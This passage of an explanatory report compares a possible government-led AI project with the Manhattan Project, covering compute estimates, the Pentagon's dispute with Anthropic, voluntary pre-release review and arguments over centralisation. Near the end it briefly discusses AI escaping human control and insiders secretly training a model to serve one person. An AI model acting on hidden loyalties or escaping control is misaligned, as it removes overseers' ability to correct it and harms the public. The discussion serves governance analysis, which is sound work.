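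The result depends heavily on the budget. At the Manhattan Project's actual peak of 0.4 per cent, or $122 billion a year, the same formula gives 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Both versions keep spending at its peak for three years.

Berg and Ho's other method used Nvidia's sales. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected further purchases averaging $230 billion a year. Together these would amount to 27 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts faster chips as several H100s. They calculate that this hardware could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days but do not show their working. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the speed assumptions in the budget formula would give about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, close to their headline figure.

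They concluded that electricity would not be the main obstacle. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority for equipment, or take power from existing plants.

The 7.4-gigawatt estimate is probably too low. Berg and Ho appear to have assumed that a chip running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed also uses only 40 per cent of its power, but chips usually draw much more than that during training. Without this adjustment, the project would need 18.5 gigawatts. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the project's 27 million would need 30 gigawatts. Even if later chips were twice as efficient,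 the project would need about 15 gigawatts, well above the planned gas capacity.

Berg and Ho also acknowledge that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt a national project, could cut off the supply of chips. A sudden rise in demand could raise chip prices. Researchers would also need time for smaller experiments before such a large run, and extra money can shorten that stage only so much.

### What private companies have built since

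Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that the installed stock roughly tripled during that year. If the stock only doubles in each of the next two years, it will reach 80 million by the end of 2027. Even with only half of that total, the United States would have more than the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected a national project to use. Private buyers are therefore likely to acquire that many chips without a national project.

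OpenAI alone might come close to that number. It has forecast that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and chips continue to become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, the company would have roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The forecast is internal, and meeting it depends on OpenAI raising a great deal more money.

But a company that owns or rents that many chips does not use them all to train one model, because it needs much of its computing power to serve customers and run experiments. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips, and the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half.

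For this reason, training runs seem likely to stay well below the national-project figure. The compute used in the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year until early 2025, the last point for which there is good public data on compute. If that pace continued from Grok 3, the largest run would use about 2 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027, between a tenth and a fifth of what Berg and Ho thought a state could manage. Runs would reach their figure in 2029 or slightly earlier.

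Individual sites are also much smaller than 27 million H100-equivalents. xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, had a 2026 target of about 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. At that pace, growing from 1.4 million to 27 million would take about two and a half years. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but moving data between them makes training harder.

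### What a state could still add

A government could bring scattered chips under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and move progress forward by about a year. Companies already pool some computing power by contract. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A government could go further and force rivals to combine, if the courts accepted its reading of the Defense Production Act. That would take computing power from customers whose fees help pay for new chips, and the government would have to replace that income.

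Priority for power and permits may matter more than extra money. Large power plants have typically taken about five years to build, and even a company with plenty of cash has to wait for turbines, grid connections and permits. Groves relied on priority ratings for the same reason. If a national project needed 15 gigawatts or more, the government's ability to move it up the queue could decide whether it finished on time.

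A state could also guard AI models against foreign spies and fund research that companies neglect, and neither task requires a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell argue that models costing as much as $100 billion to train would be national assets that need protection from theft. They also want public money for alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind most current models, in case companies have all backed the wrong approach.

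More federal money might achieve little without a clear goal. After the oil crisis of 1973, the US government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology over 35 years, more than it had spent on either the bomb or Apollo. Most observers consider the results less successful. The Congressional Research Service points out that the energy programmes had several conflicting aims and had to produce something private customers would buy, whereas the government was the customer for the bomb and the moon landings. AI is more like energy in both respects, because it has many purposes and mostly commercial buyers.

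Government money matters less than it did in 1942 because private investors are already paying for the expensive stage, but they may not be able to keep increasing their spending. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Further growth in spending would then depend on borrowing, savings or much higher revenue. If lenders lost confidence before AI revenue could cover the expansion, the government might again be the only buyer willing to finance the next stage.

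## What governments and AI companies have done since 2024

Private investors still fund frontier AI, but since 2024 the US government has become much more involved with the companies that build it. It has bought their models for the armed forces, blacklisted one of the companies, asked to examine their most capable models before release, and brought industry into a national programme to use AI for science. Officials often compare this work to the Manhattan Project. How well the comparison holds depends on which of the state's five roles (funding, owning, buying, regulating and imposing secrecy) the government has taken on.

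### The call for an AGI project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made the most direct call for a state AI project. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 members of the commission, which Congress created in 2000 to examine the security effects of trade with China, approved the report.

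They suggested giving the government the power and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also suggested that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which defence orders suppliers fill first. Groves secured a similar advantage for the bomb project in 1942.

Both measures would work through private firms, as the Manhattan Project did. But the recommendation does not specify who would own the resulting AI, who would control its use or how much it would cost. Its definition of AGI is also inconsistent, because it covers systems that are "as good as" people in every area of thought but also describes them as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme's leaders would need to choose between these goals before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded.

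Two years later, Congress had not set up such a programme.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department applied the comparison to scientific research. In November 2025, nine months after Chris Wright's remark about "Manhattan Project 2", President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and puts the Energy Department in charge of building a shared AI platform around the government's scientific data. The aim, according to the Department of Energy (2025), is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

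Genesis therefore uses AI as a research tool and is not an attempt to build AGI. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* describes twelve larger projects that the department chose in October 2026. One will simulate an experimental fusion machine, another will look for better ways to extract rare-earth elements, and a third will design microchips that can survive in space. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories lead 87, and companies lead only 19.

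The order set no budget, and Scientific American reported when Trump signed it that federal agencies' research grants had just been cut massively. The Energy Department will spend $434 million on Genesis in the programme's first year, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about 280 times as much.

Other agencies have also contributed. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion in total. Some of this money may come out of existing programmes, although Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

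Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar help, half as much as the government itself is contributing. The computing time probably costs them less than the value they assign to it. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the government paid firms to do its work.

Congress has been reluctant to pay more. Both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion budget request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft from November 2026 would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Groves never had to make this kind of case for funding, but Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting the mission and that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress.

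### The Pentagon as a customer

In mid-2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These were small sums for the companies. Anthropic, for example, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, about 400 times the maximum value of its contract, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

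The armed forces were nevertheless using Anthropic's model, Claude, in classified systems. Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, writes that the military reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions, and the company refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove them.

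Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two separate laws, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Governments normally use such powers against hostile or compromised suppliers. The decision ended Anthropic's military contracts and stopped other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that estimate.

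### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, one for each law. It won in California and lost in Washington, D.C.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the first designation was unlawful. The law behind it concerns the risk of an "adversary" compromising a national security system. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that she also found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under her ruling the military could still choose another supplier instead of Anthropic, but could not tell its contractors to stop doing unrelated business with the company.

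The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader, covering the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product, or introduce unwanted functions. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. It also decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law, too, required malice.

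The majority gave most weight to two incidents. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that the model would not answer, and Anthropic had raised objections to a possible military operation that its terms of use did not allow. The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to co-operate during an operation, and the court found this concern reasonable.

Parts of the government's case were weak. By the time of the ruling, Anthropic had resolved the refusals and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The judges considered it a sufficient risk that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI developer, since every developer trains its own models and most issue updates.

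OpenAI's contracts also make the Pentagon's position harder to understand, because their limits sound very similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI says the contracts forbid the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The exact wording may differ, and OpenAI says that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone". The Pentagon may therefore have objected less to Anthropic's limits than to letting the supplier decide how they applied.

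In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the Anthropic blacklist despite comments from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) treated this as a sign that the administration was divided over the company.

The Pentagon gave itself until 30 September to end all work with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case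 Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on. In the meantime, the second designation remains in force.

### Why ownership mattered

Anthropic could set conditions on the Pentagon's use of Claude because it owned the model and the Pentagon was only a customer. No contractor on the Manhattan Project had that kind of leverage. DuPont could leave Hanford, but it had no say over what the Army did with the plutonium, and the scientists who signed Szilard's petition could not withdraw their work.

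Each side could therefore refuse to deal with the other. The government also tried to stop its contractors from using Claude, which went further than an ordinary dissatisfied customer would. But it did not seize the model, direct Anthropic's research or prevent the company from raising money. Anthropic completed its record share sale less than two months after the appeals court ruled against the company.

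A company more dependent on government contracts might have given in. The government may also have stronger powers than it used. The Pentagon did not test the Defense Production Act in court, so lawyers still do not know whether the government could use the Act to force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions.

### Government review before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed a new order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which is mainly about cyber-attacks. It asks agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

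Under Trump's executive order, a developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Officials and the company can choose those partners together, giving priority to improving the security of critical infrastructure. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes the period as 30 days before deployment. The order's wording is narrower, because the period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be before the public does.

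Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise a licensing or approval system. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it would make American companies less competitive. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

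Biden's order, since revoked, required companies to report on their own models. Trump's order is voluntary, and companies that take part let officials examine the model itself. Officials could therefore learn far more about what a model can do, and somewhat earlier than the public.

Putting the NSA in charge has drawbacks. Outside researchers cannot check classified tests, and the NSA is part of a department that also buys AI for military use. A company that wants Pentagon contracts might find it hard to decline a voluntary review, especially after the treatment of Anthropic. OpenAI supports federal testing but has suggested that the Commerce Department's CAISI could run it.

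Developers still decide when to start training a new model. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that he called the decision precautionary and that the company might extend the delay if unsatisfied with its progress. Anthropic could make this change without asking anyone in government, whereas Groves and his superiors controlled the Manhattan Project's schedule.

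### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's new name for AI in general. The signatories agreed to strengthen internal controls, use an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The Accord is the administration's main safety agreement, but it has no legal force. Anthropic signed it four days after losing its appeal, while the Pentagon considered the company a risk to national security.

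On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Groves had a very different job directing the Manhattan Project. The Force has 120 days to complete its first task, which would put the deadline in early February 2027.

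The choice of Clayton could still matter, because an intelligence chief has access to classified assessments of foreign AI and is used to working in secret. But a consultative body without its own laboratories or a large budget is closer to the Uranium Committee of 1939 than to the Manhattan District.

The Justice Department has set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton's. It will co-ordinate investigations and prosecutions, including cases in which foreign states or criminals misuse AI. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* dates the founding memo to 13 October and the public announcement to 5 November. The task force will also advise on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Todd Blanche, the attorney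 general, as saying that "SI development will continue to be powered by American innovators". The administration evidently expected private firms to keep building the technology.

### After the November elections

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports an early count of at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats for the party. Novak and Engadget expect the new majorities to investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration, but this is political commentary, not an announced plan.

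The elections had not visibly changed the government's role in AI by the end of November. The Justice Department announced its task force two days after the vote, and the Pentagon continued to defend its blacklist in court. The president can continue the review system and the Super Intelligence Force without new laws. Genesis depends much more on Congress, although the outgoing Congress had already refused to give it the money the White House wanted.

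A Democratic Congress could pass a law requiring model testing, but Trump could veto it. Democrats do not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him without Republican support.

### China's mixture of state and private development

China also relies on private companies for much of its frontier AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Alibaba is a publicly traded internet company. But the Chinese state has more ways of influencing private firms than the US government does. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces, and the Communist Party can pressure executives without having to win in an independent court.

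State money is also more important. China's third national semiconductor fund, created in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (roughly $47 billion) in capital. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes large subsidies for chips, AI and other industries where Beijing wants self-sufficiency. It also reports that state-owned enterprises made up 54 per cent of the market value of China's 100 largest listed companies in June 2024. The commission's job is to look for security threats from China, so it may tend to overestimate central direction. Its figure also covers companies across the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about who controls DeepSeek's research.

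The Chinese programme most like the Manhattan Project concerns chips rather than AI models. The most advanced chips require machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and Western export controls prevent China from buying them. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of such a machine with the help of former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. Huawei, a private company, helped to co-ordinate the state-backed effort, which people involved likened to the Manhattan Project.

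The prototype could produce the right kind of light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for one in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. These details come from unnamed sources and are difficult to check.

Like the American bomb programme, this Chinese project has a state goal, strict secrecy and a scarce physical product that its government cannot buy. It is even closer to the Soviet programme, because the Shenzhen engineers are also copying something they know works, and some of them have helped build it before. The project therefore carries less scientific risk than the Manhattan Project did.

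How soon a technology can earn money helps explain why states might control one part of AI development and leave another to private firms. China's AI companies can make money from their models, so they have a reason to build them without state orders. Copying ASML's chipmaking machine requires many years of spending before there is anything to sell. In that respect, the project is more like the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, although a working machine would eventually have commercial customers.

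### How the roles compare with 1942 to 1946

The table compares the US government's role in the atomic bomb with its role in frontier AI at the end of November 2026. The last column lists changes that would be good evidence of a move towards state control.

| Role | Atomic bomb, 1942–46 | Frontier AI, November 2026 | Evidence of a real turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Paid for almost the whole programme | Pays for research grants and military uses, while private money pays for frontier models | Congress pays for the chips or training of a frontier model |
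| Owner | Owned the plants, bomb material and most new patents | Owns no leading frontier model or developer | Government takes title to model weights, or control of a developer |
| Buyer | Only customer | One customer among many | Government orders take priority over most commercial customers |
| Regulator | Directed the work, then made it a legal monopoly in 1946 | Offers voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities | Developers need permission to train or release a model |
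| Secrecy | Controlled publication, patents and what each worker knew | Classifies its own tests, while companies decide most of what to publish about their models | Government classifies private research or bans publication |

The government has become a significant customer for AI and has begun to examine models, but it has not taken over any of the five roles as fully as it did with the bomb. The largest difference is in ownership. Buying more AI would not change this, because the Pentagon can spend billions on models and still have to accept or reject a company's terms. The government's stake in Intel does not change it either, because the stake is passive.

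Official language is most misleading about the government's role as a funder. The Genesis order invokes the Manhattan Project and its urgency, but the programme mainly funds the use of AI in science, so even tripling its budget would not make it a state project to build frontier AI.

Secrecy is harder to judge because the evidence may itself be secret. AI companies already hide their training methods from competitors, so a move to government secrecy might be hard to notice at first from what they publish. Clearer signs would be developers requiring security clearances for most research staff or suddenly cancelling commercial releases without explanation.

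The Anthropic dispute is hard to place in the table. The Pentagon used its position as a buyer to coerce and punish a supplier, but the military lost access to Claude as a result. A government moving towards state control would have wanted to secure the model for itself. It would have been a much clearer step towards the arrangements of 1942 if the Pentagon had used the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude on its own terms and the courts had allowed it.

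A priority order of this kind is probably the first sign to look for. Nationalising a company would take a great deal of money and probably a new law, whereas the government already has a system for ranking defence orders. The commission's proposed DX rating would let a state project get chips and power equipment before commercial buyers, even while private firms still owned the models.

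## Arguments over whether a government should lead AI development

People who talk about a Manhattan Project for AI may be predicting that a government will take over the technology, or recommending that it should. Someone can hold either view without the other. Governments' actions so far are mostly evidence about the prediction. The recommendation depends on whether one state project would be safer than several private ones.

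### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the prediction in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. His argument rests on three premises:

1. Investment in AI will keep growing enormously. Spending, computing power and the efficiency of the software will each rise about a hundredfold, and better tools and training will improve the models further.
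2. This growth will be enough to produce AGI, which could do every cognitive job quickly and on a vast scale.
3. AGI will be essential to military competition between states.

He concluded that the US government would take charge between late 2026 and 2028. It would move a few hundred leading researchers to a secure site and guard their secrets in a race against China, while a computing cluster costing about $1 trillion was built at record speed.

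The premise about investment has grown stronger since then, with global capital spending on AI approaching $1 trillion a year. People still dispute whether this spending will produce AGI, but models have improved enough that the US government wants to examine some of them for hacking abilities before release. The military premise also looks stronger, since the Pentagon already uses AI in classified work and has asked Congress for much more AI funding.

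But these premises imply a state takeover only if a government must also control the development of such an important technology to protect and exploit it. So far, the evidence is against this assumption. At the end of November 2026, the government had not publicly taken over any frontier developer, although most of Aschenbrenner's period was still to come.

### Tabarrok's reply and three earlier technologies

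The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied a month later. He accepted Aschenbrenner's main premises but argued that they would also have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity, steel or computing. Armies cannot fight without these technologies, but governments mostly just buy them.

Tabarrok argued that nuclear weapons are the exception among military technologies because the state oversees much of their supply chain and is the only customer. Most military equipment comes from an open industrial base, with a few secret steps at the end. A B-2 bomber, for example, takes particular blueprints and engineers to build, but anyone can generate the electricity used in building it. He therefore expected governments to buy AI, build their own tools with it and protect those tools, without owning the whole industry.

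The history of electricity mostly supports his argument. Private companies and towns built the early power stations, and armies used the electricity. Some governments later took over the industry, but Britain did not nationalise its electricity supply until 1948, more than sixty years after the first public power stations opened. It did so to reorganise a basic service, and military secrecy had little to do with the decision.

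The jet engine fits Tabarrok's argument less well. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a design in 1930, but the Air Ministry was not interested, and he let the patent lapse because he could not afford the renewal fee. In 1936 private investors helped him set up Power Jets, which ran its first engine the next year. The ministry then began to pay for the work, became the company's main source of money and assigned manufacturing to other firms. In 1944 the government nationalised Power Jets.

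The case of Whittle's firm, Power Jets, shows that a state can take over the private developer of a military technology. But Power Jets was easy to absorb because it was short of money and had essentially one customer. The government also left manufacturing to private companies such as Rolls-Royce. Today's leading AI developers have many customers and investors, so a government would find it much harder to gain control of them by funding them.

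A government can have far more influence over an industry than an ordinary customer has, even without owning it, as the US government did in early computing. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and its designers then left their university to start a company. Air-defence contracts helped IBM become the leading computer maker in the 1950s, and the government was also the main buyer of the first microchips. Commercial buyers later became more important. AI companies found commercial customers before they had large military orders, so the Pentagon has less influence over them than it had over the early chipmakers.

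Tabarrok is right that states seldom own whole industries for military reasons, but he understates how much they can shape an industry as its first big buyer or main funder. The government's behaviour since 2025 has mostly supported his view. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic but did not try to seize its model.

### Chips as a point of control

AI and the bomb, unlike electricity and steel, each depend on a scarce input that a few organisations control. AI needs advanced chips, and the bomb needs enriched uranium. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that the supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

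This makes state control more feasible than Tabarrok's examples suggest. But a government can exercise control without owning the developers, by restricting chip exports or licensing large data centres while private firms continue to train the models. The US government also could not simply copy what it did at Oak Ridge, because a Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced AI chips, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

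Control over chips also becomes less useful as software improves. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a rival who learns the method needs only a tenth as many chips. Aschenbrenner expected the government to guard these discoveries as closely as the finished models. The need to protect such discoveries is a better argument for bringing researchers into a secret project than the scarcity of chips alone.

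A government might also act too late. Officials may not see the need to take control until an AI system can do advanced research by itself, and by then several companies and countries could have enough chips and expertise to build their own. In that case, Aschenbrenner could be right about the technology and its military importance but wrong that the government will take over its development.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether economic pressure could lead to a single project even without a government decision. As training becomes more expensive, fewer companies can afford it, but the number need not fall to one. If training an AGI costs $100 billion and selling its services earns $250 billion, two companies could each train one, split the revenue, and still make a profit. The example is a little optimistic because competition would probably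 lower prices and reduce total revenue, but antitrust laws would also discourage a merger.

The leading project might instead use AI to improve its own AI so quickly that nobody could catch up. Forethought takes this risk seriously but thinks governments could limit it, for example by making the leader sell its slightly older models to competitors. It mainly replies to predictions like Aschenbrenner's by arguing that heavy government involvement can take other forms, such as defence contracts and public-private partnerships.

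### A finished weapon or a general input

The disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Tabarrok depends largely on whether advanced AI will be more like an atomic bomb or electricity. An atomic bomb is a finished weapon with no other use. If an AGI is similar, and can plan a campaign, break into enemy networks and design new weapons on command, a government has a strong reason to keep everyone else from having one. Electricity is an input that an army has to combine with machines, people and plans. If AI is more like that, the government can buy the same models as everyone else and keep secret only what it does with them.

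Aschenbrenner himself supplied some evidence for the second view. He noted that GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent of the problems on a test of real programming work, but 14 to 23 per cent when another company's software let it plan its work and use tools. Tabarrok cited this against him, arguing that if outside firms can turn a general model into a useful product, the armed forces can do the same in secret.

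That argument is weaker now because AI developers train their models to use tools and finish long tasks, which leaves customers less to add. In its voluntary reviews, the government also treats a model's hacking ability as dangerous before any army or criminal has adapted the model.

Protecting only the last, military steps of AI development would not be enough, because stolen model weights are already the finished product, whereas a spy who steals a bomber's design still has to build the bomber.

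The Pentagon, however, has so far used AI much as Tabarrok expected, buying general-purpose models from several companies and running them in its own classified systems. Models with strong hacking abilities are probably both inputs and weapons, because the same skills help companies find and repair flaws in their software. A government that took these models away from private users would also deprive the people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids.

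### One Western project or several

A government takeover of AI development might be a good idea even if it is avoidable. The most detailed comparison of a single Western project with several competing ones is a research note by Forethought, which describes it as rough. The note focuses on four issues.

Companies that fear a competitor will overtake them have a reason to neglect safety. Merging companies into a single project would remove most of this pressure, although teams inside it might still compete. But it would also remove the benefits of competition, which gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible and try to sell products that customers can trust. Regulation might slow a race without a merger.

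A single government project could widen the United States' lead over China by pooling the chips that companies now hold separately, though bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might cancel out the gain. A larger lead could make the United States safer by giving it time to slow down later, when the most dangerous systems were close. However, a president who had justified the project as a race would find it politically harder to pause. China might also respond by centralising its own research, stealing more secrets or blockading Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar danger, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI.

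**Security.** One project would have fewer computer systems to defend and better access to government help. It would also be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought expects that the project's models would be harder to steal but that other states would put more effort into stealing them.

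Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct and less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also be closer to the president. Someone inside might secretly train the AI to serve a particular person, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country.

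Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that it could easily be wrong. Its judgement depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10 per cent. Readers who think the risk is much higher could accept the rest of its analysis and still prefer a single project.

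The events of 2025 and 2026 weaken Forethought's hope that regulation could calm a race between companies, because the US government has replaced a binding reporting rule with voluntary reviews and a voluntary accord. They also support its expectation that China would respond to American pressure, as the secret project in Shenzhen to copy Western chipmaking machines suggests.

They also strengthen its concern about power, since the staff of a state project could not have refused the Pentagon's terms as Anthropic did.

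There is less new evidence about security, because neither companies nor governments publish a full record of attempted thefts.

### The case for state control

The best argument for a single state project assumes that one mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible. Suppose that five companies are each building AGI and that each has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company fails is:

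1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent

A single project that was just as careful would have a 2 per cent chance of failure. These numbers are only an illustration, and a single project could be less careful than the companies it replaced. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that one responsible company might share a reliable safety method or publish evidence alarming enough to make its rivals stop. But one careless developer could undo the work of many careful ones if AI is much easier to misuse than to defend against.

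A single project could also set one rule for when to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy lets it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer is overtaking it. A state project with no domestic competitor could face this pressure only from foreign rivals. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against concentrated power, accepts that separate developers may find it harder to co-ordinate on high safety standards.

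Security is another reason for state involvement. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a foreign state requires the fourth or fifth level. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes how the Army surrounded each Manhattan Project site with guards and covert surveillance during the war. But the state could offer this kind of protection to several companies, so security is a better argument for government help than for a single project.

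One argument for government leadership is that elected governments have a better claim than company executives to make decisions that could change everyone's life. This argument depends on real democratic oversight, and the Manhattan Project had very little. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president.

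The weakness of voluntary rules has strengthened the case for state control since 2025. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next models is evidence that a company can slow down on its own, but a short delay by one developer does not prove that all of them would stop in an emergency. The Pentagon dispute weakens the premise that the state would be more careful than the companies, because the company was the side that wanted limits.

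### Safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI research, but proposes seven features that would make such a project safer:

- **Reporting.** Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. They could also register dissent anonymously through a representative.
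- **Emergency pauses.** Any technical employee could stop a training run. Keeping it stopped would require increasingly senior approval, and the board would have the final decision.
- **An independent board.** Civilian technical experts would have legal power to approve or reject major steps.
- **Audit and risk monitoring.** Internal auditors would check how managers handled risk, while a separate team estimated the chance of catastrophe.
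- **A geopolitics division.** This body would follow rival projects and plan for theft, military threats or an attempted power grab from inside.
- **Verification research.** A dedicated team would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI.
- **Limits on automated research.** The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have when they helped to build their successors.

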